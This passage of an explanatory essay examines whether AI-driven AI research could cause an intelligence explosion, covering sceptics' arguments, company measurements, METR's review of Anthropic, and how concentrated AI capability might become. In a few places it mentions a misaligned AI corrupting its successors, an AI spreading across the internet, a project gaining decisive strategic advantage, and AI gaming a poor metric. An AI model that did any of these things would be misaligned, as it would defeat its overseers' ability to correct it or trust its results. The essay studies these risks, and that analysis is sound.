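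Data might be a more lasting constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Companies can make their own data in mathematics and coding, because a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can generate many problems and keep only those with verified solutions. But in biology, getting an answer may take months in a laboratory, and more computing power doesn't make cells grow much faster.

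Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, made a broader version of this objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but growth also depended on changes in agriculture, transport, law and finance. The comparison supports expecting gradual growth across the economy, but it is less useful for judging software research, which needs far fewer kinds of input than an industrial society.

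### The rising price of progress

In 2026 several sceptics turned from historical comparisons to data about AI itself. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago, compared AI progress with research spending. According to Noahpinion, they found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

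The self-improvement loop could still explode even if each improvement is harder to make than the last. With β at 0.5 in Jones's equation, a fixed staff needs 41% longer for each doubling of efficiency than for the one before. If AI supplies the researchers, however, progress accelerates if λ is 0.7 and slows down if it is 0.4. Garicano and Imas's finding makes an explosion less likely than it would be if improvements did not get harder, but how much less depends on what extra AI researchers can contribute.

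Naam doubts that AI self-improvement will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects it eventually to improve itself without human help, but he argues that full automation would not remove diminishing returns. He also estimates that today's feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers improve AI, is several times too weak to sustain itself.

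In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam cites figures from OpenAI showing that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, the number of experiments would grow with roughly the tenth root of token use, so doubling the experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

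The comparison may reflect a shortage of chips rather than a failure of AI labour. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power cannot run 124 times as many experiments, however many agents suggest them. The extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments, which would not be reflected in a simple count of experiments. In either case, the number of tokens used is a misleading measure of research.

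Naam adds that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with helping to maintain its current pace. On his reading, the self-improvement loop already works, but the growing difficulty of research cancels out its gains. By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic that found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far.

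### What a million agents would add

Forecasts of a software explosion usually assume that AI companies could run millions of automated researchers at once. In his second essay, Naam asks what those researchers would achieve together. He ranks the possibilities from independent jobs, where twice the workers do twice the work, to cases where extra workers add almost nothing.

| How output depends on the number of agents | Agents needed to double output | Effect of 1,000 times as many agents |
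|---|---|---|
| In proportion (exponent 1) | 2 times as many | 1,000 times the output |
| Exponent 0.5 | 4 times | 32 times |
| Exponent 0.2 | 32 times | 4 times |
| Exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2 times |
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting point | The same fixed gain for each tenfold increase |

Eth and Davidson's illustrative model is on the top row, where twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues' projection goes further, since doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Naam finds that the clearest experiments with large teams of agents are on the bottom row or below it. Adding agents gets a large number of tasks done sooner, but it does much less to help a team solve harder problems.

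If research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, a self-improvement loop that relied solely on adding researchers would slow down. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers, every doubling of software efficiency doubles their number, and each doubling takes 10% more research than the last. After twenty doublings it has about a billion researchers. Their output, measured as the base-10 logarithm of their number, has only tripled, from 3 to 9. The next doubling takes nearly seven times as much research as the first, so progress is less than half as fast as it was at the start.

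Some independent evidence supports Naam. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes how researchers compared single agents with five kinds of team, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning. Given the same amount of computing, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team. The researchers suggest that information gets lost whenever one agent passes its work to another. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, because dividing the work helped filter out the errors.

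That experiment held computing power constant, so it shows that teams use a given amount of it inefficiently, but leaves open whether adding more would help. It also used older models and tested them only on text.

OpenAI's newer systems are the main reason to expect better results. In September 2026, the company announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* explains that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. In most earlier teams, the models had learned to work alone, and people designed the structure in which they worked together.

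Naam replies that the number of agents in the run does not show how much each one added. A success by 10,000 agents is consistent with almost any row of the table. To measure what each agent added, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and compare the results.

But Naam's evidence may understate what a large workforce could do. Many of the experiments measure how often a team solves a fixed set of hard problems, and that score must flatten as it approaches 100%. An AI laboratory has thousands of separate problems and can assign different agents to each. A better model also makes every agent more capable, so self-improvement does not depend only on adding more agents. Naam's results count most heavily against forecasts that treat a million copies of today's models as equal to a million excellent researchers with different ideas.

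### Patel's replies

Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, published an essay on self-improvement in the autumn of 2026 and then answered some of his critics. His main argument, which Noahpinion quotes, is that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI improves this quickly wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and that it can do both in AI research.

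He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it would work ten times as fast and would not stop for nights and weekends. But this is an estimate of effort, and the sceptics argue that extra effort might achieve little.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel largely agrees about the present, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but cannot edit his videos. He expects AI to become good at AI research first, and expects that research to make later models more general. He thinks that within a year of a system such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, AI could make as much progress as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6,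 which took about six years.

Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that the difficult part of research is deciding what to measure. If developers choose a poor measure, AI will find ways to raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 writing could work out general relativity.

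He adds that a real improvement in learning usually shows up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve translation, but their design also worked for general text and images. This breadth makes it harder for an AI to succeed by exploiting the flaws of any single test.

Wu also objected that good metrics depend on data and training environments, and that Patel avoids this problem by assuming AI will automate the data. Patel replied with a study he had funded, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main training stage than better designs did. The data improved mostly because of new ways to filter text and generate synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can develop without expertise in law or medicine. AI that automated their work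 could therefore improve the data too.

That is a good answer for the main training stage, though it may not extend to skills that people rarely write down. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts the wider inference and suggests that intelligence may consist of a great many abilities that developers have to build separately. If so, rapid gains in mathematics and coding would do little for most other jobs.

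Patel's replies are strongest against the claim that AI has no reliable target when it does research. They do less to answer Whitfill and Wu's second specification. A laboratory can measure exactly how well a model trained with a new method predicts text, but it has to train the model first, and Patel's automated researchers would all need chips to do that.

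## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research, which provide some direct evidence in the dispute over what automated researchers could achieve. The figures measure three different things: the share of the work AI does, how much it speeds up the researchers, and how much it speeds up AI progress. AI can do most of the work without speeding up progress much.

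Suppose a researcher spends 60% of each week on code, and AI takes over nearly all of that work and does it in a tenth of the time. A week's work now takes 46% of a week, so the researcher gets about 2.2 times as much done. But research also needs chips for experiments. If researchers' work has a one-third weight in total research effort and chips have the rest, total effort rises by only about 30% (2.2 to the power of ⅓ is 1.3). Faster coding also doesn't make training runs larger, and larger runs produce much of the improvement in models. If better algorithms account for 40% of the improvement, models get better about 12% faster, even though AI now writes nearly all the code.

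### What the developers report

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Staff were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since AI can produce long-winded code as easily as useful code.

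In September Anthropic published a chart that sorts its research work by how much Claude contributed. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work it led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the contributions. Naam points out that, on the same chart, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks and completed none autonomously. AI's share of Anthropic's research was therefore zero, about a quarter or more than 90%, depending on how much Claude must contribute for the work to count.

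OpenAI grouped its internal research tasks by how long they would take a person, and recorded whether its models succeeded with or without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks required human help. Alongside these results, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. A system can meet this definition and still fail at many short tasks when working alone, because the definition allows for human direction.

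There is some evidence on judgement as well as coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This is relevant to the sceptics' argument that AI lacks the taste to choose worthwhile projects, but choosing the next step in a project that people have set up is easier than choosing the project.

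Companies have mostly measured how much AI speeds up researchers by asking them. Anthropic's engineers estimated a speed-up of about four times, according to the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People seem to be poor judges of their own speed-up. In May METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the framing and granularity of the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A METR trial in early 2025 had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive.

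### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's help is large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. The answer depends on three quantities:

- The returns to research effort, r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1.
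- How many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) a gain in efficiency adds. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms are worth as much as more computing power in training. Across existing models, each doubling of computing power goes with about 4.5 points.
- How much one more ECI point raises research effort. Nobody has measured this well.

They therefore calculated how large the unmeasured quantity would have to be. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the next doubling takes twice the research effort to achieve at the same pace. Progress accelerates only if the extra 4.5 points at least double that effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

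They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding tool Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as the Mythos Preview survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A 4.5-point gain would then raise research effort by a little under 50%, but the loop needs 100%.

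On these numbers, the loop would have to be almost twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam, using what he calls the best current data, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues themselves give two reasons to think that 9% is too high. They consider the engineers' fourfold estimate very likely exaggerated, and they note that speeding up people's work raises research output by a smaller factor, because labour is only one input.

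The table applies their formula to other values they mention. A twofold speed-up is the top of the range from METR's survey of technical workers. The one-third share comes from an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. The usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year covers only pretraining, the main stage of training on text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that it grows tenfold a year when all stages are included.

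| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Speed-up of researchers over 16 ECI points | Part of research effort that speeds up | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4-fold | all | 1.8 times |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | all | 3.6 times |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | one-third | 5.3 times |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | one-third | 10.7 times |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | one-third | 2.5 times |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | all | already strong enough |

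So how much AI speeds up researchers and how much of research effort depends on them can together produce Naam's range almost exactly. This is a reconstruction from Cunningham and colleagues' formula, not Naam's own arithmetic. He attributes the loop's weakness to diminishing returns at every step, and a lower r would have the same effect. If the fourfold speed-up applied to all research effort, r would have to be between about 0.2 and 0.4 to give his figures.

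As the last row shows, if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% is above it. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would mean a lower r and a higher threshold for the same growth in efficiency. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

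The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have added much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. To measure the gain properly, they want companies to run randomised trials of what extra capability adds to research, and to publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

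### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In 2026 METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress using data from inside Anthropic. Its staff worked on the data between 12 August and 29 October and published their report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz says they could see scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

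METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main evidence in the public version of its report is the AECI, Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

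The public ECI has risen fairly steadily since 2024, so the choice of index matters. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of why it differs from Anthropic's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks that models do independently, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's. He pays most attention to Anthropic's because coding is more useful for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable for judging whether AI research is accelerating, but Anthropic's index is a weaker basis for conclusions about AI in general.

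METR also had data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could fit a different account, in which capability jumped once with Mythos and then kept improving at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they continue the faster trend. They are also why METR's 1.9 is higher than the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had given in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

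METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, because compute had not been growing any faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but warned that this number is very uncertain. Taken literally, it means AI accounts for about 0.7 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, and progress would otherwise have been only about 1.2 times as fast. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four public measures, and attributed it to a cause other than AI use, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

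If growth in computing power did not speed up, then progress in algorithms, data and everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose computing power for training grows 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold. For the two together to advance 1.9 times as fast, with computing power still growing at the same rate, efficiency would now have to grow about 30-fold a year. These figures are for the industry, not for Anthropic, but they show how strong a claim METR is making. METR had itself thought a marked acceleration unlikely because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. It explains this in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

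The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by as much. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold speed-up of researchers would have corresponded to less than a twofold speed-up of AI progress.

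Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and contributed little entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that such autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no bottleneck in sight, but this finding covered only the next 12 months, and METR was not confident in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

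A doubled pace is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Their estimate is for a case where the number of chips and human researchers stops growing, and both were still growing at Anthropic. AI could double the pace of research once and then need ever more chips to maintain that pace.

### Objections to the METR report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid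 Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes two objections from sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The first is that the report lacks empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. The second is that Anthropic's capabilities seem to depend on spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than the capabilities are. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection, because Anthropic can keep the growth of its training runs steady while spending far more on chips for experiments and for running AI agents. In that case AI would be the immediate cause of the acceleration, but the acceleration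 would be funded by rising spending and would stop when spending could no longer rise.

METR gave several reasons it might have exaggerated the speedup. The AECI covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the later rate look high by comparison. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and gains on the AECI had sometimes understated the change in what models could do in the real world.

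Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the report's best evidence and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic therefore stood to gain if investors believed its products were improving at record speed. But METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August. After comparing it with the private version and other internal data, METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

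In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku card raised this to about 1.7 later that autumn. A few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic amended the filing for its share offering to say that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The filing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies use such documents to warn investors about things that might happen. After reading METR's report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks.

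Outsiders cannot confirm either the 1.9 or the 80% because of the redactions. METR's account is still the best available, because its staff saw the internal data and had no obvious interest in finding an acceleration they had not expected. The doubling on well-specified tasks is better supported than the share due to AI, because METR could calculate the doubling from test scores but had to judge what would have happened without AI to estimate the share.

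### What forecasters and researchers expected

The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August 2025 METR had asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave it a 20% chance by 2029. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, was 8%. A threefold speedup was also the upper end of what METR thought plausible for Anthropic in October 2026, although that estimate applies to one company and to benchmark scores.

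Mowshowitz estimates that the speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Naam concludes from OpenAI's research tasks that AI is behind the scenario. *AI 2027* forecast that in July 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 11 hours. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's own research is 15 minutes, which is 44 times shorter, although Naam accepts that the tasks are not directly comparable. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz compares the pace of progress and Naam compares how long AI can work alone. Together they suggest that AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that this happened earlier than the scenario's autonomous researchers would have achieved it.

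Extrapolating the share of work done by AI gives much earlier dates for full automation. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's chart and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the chart covers only a few months, and the last tasks that AI takes over may be those that need the most judgement.

AI researchers were worried about the automation of AI research before any of these measurements appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including 11 who worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine from universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, on which AI first speeds up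 programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

These numbers do not represent AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. All but two participants were comfortable discussing or speculating about an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automation. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) overstated this result, reporting that all but two said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

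Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer about public access, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for keeping the models internal were that a release would help competitors and that the company could make better use of its limited chips. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others replied that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors and cannot afford to hold a good model back. A year later Anthropic was selling Claude to the public while its staff worked with a more capable, unreleased model.

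## How concentrated AI capability would be

A company that keeps its best model for internal use might still run millions of copies of it as researchers. That is one system if we count models, and millions if we count running copies.

### Copies, models and owners

People who call AI capability "distributed" may mean that there are many copies of one model, many different models, or many independent owners. A million copies of Claude on Anthropic's computers are distributed only in the first sense. They had the same training, so they probably have the same flaws, and one company decides what they work on. If Anthropic ran fifty different models instead, a flaw in one might be absent from the others, but the company would still control them all.

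Conversely, when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), thousands of independent owners can run the same model. None of them controls the others, but every copy shares any hidden flaw. Ord warns that self-improvement could let a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Having many owners would be little protection if they all relied on that AI's successors.

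Yudkowsky imagines an AI that spreads across the internet. This is a local takeoff, however many computers the AI occupies, because all the copies pursue the same goals. Hanson forecasts that leaks and trade will keep rivals close in capability, which requires many independent owners.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. He argues that this depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start over the next project. If takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same rival starts its own when the leader is a twentieth of the way through, and other projects have time to join them. If takeoff lasts about a year, the leader might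 or might not gain a decisive advantage.

Earlier technology races show how large the gap between a leader and its closest rival can be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States put a satellite into orbit less than four months after Sputnik. Both gaps are longer than a takeoff that lasts days and far shorter than one that lasts decades.

Whoever develops advanced AI first would not necessarily dominate everyone else. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but did not gain control of the world. It had few bombs at first, and its rivals had large armies. A lead in AI is decisive only if the leader can use it to do something that rivals can't resist or undo. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They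 add that the spread of AI to other states could prevent this, and that progress in fields where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable.

### A rival four months behind

Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, one four months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, for as long as that growth continues.

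On a hyperbolic curve, the ratio grows over time. With a growth exponent of p = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. If the leader has m months left, the rival, four months behind, has m + 4, so the leader is ahead by a factor of (m + 4)/m.

| Months before the leader's curve reaches infinity | Time the leader needs for its next doubling | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
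|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 months | 1.2 |
| 12 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 months | 2 |
| 1 | about 2 weeks | 5 |
| ½ | about 1 week | 9 |

For most of this period, the leader's advantage is smaller under hyperbolic growth than under exponential growth, where the leader stays 1.6 times as capable as its rival. The hyperbolic leader passes that ratio only about seven months before the end. The rival is four months behind throughout, so measuring the gap in months would not show the leader pulling away.

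Lowering p to 1.5 squares each ratio in the table, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 4 with four months left and 25 with one month left. The ratios are larger because capability on that curve grows twice as fast with the same time left.

The real curve has to flatten at some point, and then the rival catches up. Suppose p is 2 and the leader hits a ceiling with one month left, when it is five times as capable as its rival. The rival keeps improving, so the ratio falls to 4 after one month, 3 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four, when the two are level. Whether the leader ever had a decisive advantage depends on what it could do in those four months.

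It also depends on what the ratio measures. If it measures algorithmic efficiency, a factor of 5 means the leader can run five times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips. A rival with five times as many chips could run just as many. The example doesn't show how much military or economic power a factor of 5 would bring.

### Copying, theft and sharing

The example so far assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival could copy each advance after one month instead of reproducing it after four, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 2 with one month left, instead of 5. But to keep the leader's advantage down to 20%, the rival would have to copy faster as growth sped up. It could take nearly five months to copy an advance when the leader has 24 months left, but only 24 days when four months are left and six days when one month is left.

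A rival that stole the leading developer's model weights would immediately have the same model, though it would still need chips to run it and skill to build the next one. The leader could also share its weights voluntarily, which would keep rivals level with it for as long as it kept sharing. If it published only its methods, rivals would catch up more slowly, because each would have to train its own model.

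Companies can also copy through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output and requires only access to the other company's product. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies in late July 2026. Less than a week earlier, China's Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open model that came much closer to the leading closed ones. A developer can prevent distillation by keeping a model entirely internal, so that rivals never see its output.

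Voluntary sharing of model weights has become less dependable. RedMonk found that developers were taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons had shifted from safety reviews towards commercial interests. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept their successor, Muse Spark, closed. Alibaba released a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest one. Developers that share weights for business reasons could stop when a lead becomes most valuable.

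### Drexler's services

Bostrom's question assumes that each project is trying to build a single superintelligent system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that very advanced AI could instead take the form of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which capability is spread over many services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then delivers a result. In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic and a third design the trial, while people choose between the options at each stage.

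The services become comprehensive because developing new services is one of them. Drexler therefore accepts recursive self-improvement and expects AI to automate AI research. But he expects the improvement to happen across the whole research process, in which some systems write code, others generate data and others run tests. No single system has to rewrite itself or have goals beyond its current task.

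One objection to Drexler's view is that agents able to pursue a long project alone would be more useful than a collection of services that people have to connect, so competition would push developers towards agents. Another is that Drexler emphasised specialised systems, whereas the same general language model can translate, write code and prove theorems. But customers mostly use these models as services, one task at a time. METR's finding that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted staff, and did little entirely on its own, is closer to Drexler's picture of research than to Yudkowsky's. OpenAI's long runs with thousands of agents are further from Drexler's picture.

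Drexler's model describes how AI systems are organised but leaves open who owns them. The many bounded services could belong to many firms or to one. If a single company owned them all and its rivals were far behind, it could hold a decisive strategic advantage without building a superintelligent agent.

### How close the developers are

Several companies had models near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in May 2026. The table lists the best score from each of seven developers, using Epoch AI's data.

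| Developer | Country | Model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

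About four points separate the four American companies, and their confidence intervals overlap. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, a four-point gap is three to four months of progress.

The lead has also passed quickly from model to model since GPT-4, which stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks at the top. Some of these models replaced another from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's o1, which kept it until late March 2025. Each model led for a little over three months, so OpenAI led for more than six. The count also includes lead changes based on differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

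Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how quickly capability spreads beyond the leading companies. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from January to late May 2026, up from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure uses a lenient test that counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months, which is also about how long the frontier takes to rise by 8 points.

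Later figures are similar. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated a gap of about 4.4 months using METR's time horizons and data up to 1 September 2026. According to *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois*, the best closed model could do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one, which is close to the factor of 1.6 in the exponential example.

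Mozilla also estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. This extrapolation is doubtful because Mozilla's fit puts the best closed models at 8 to 12 hours, while METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

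The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long after the first public closed model with an equal score each open model's weights came out. Most were two to six months behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. No better open model had come out by 3 December 2026, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Release-day measurements therefore understate the average gap.

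### The gap on cyberattacks

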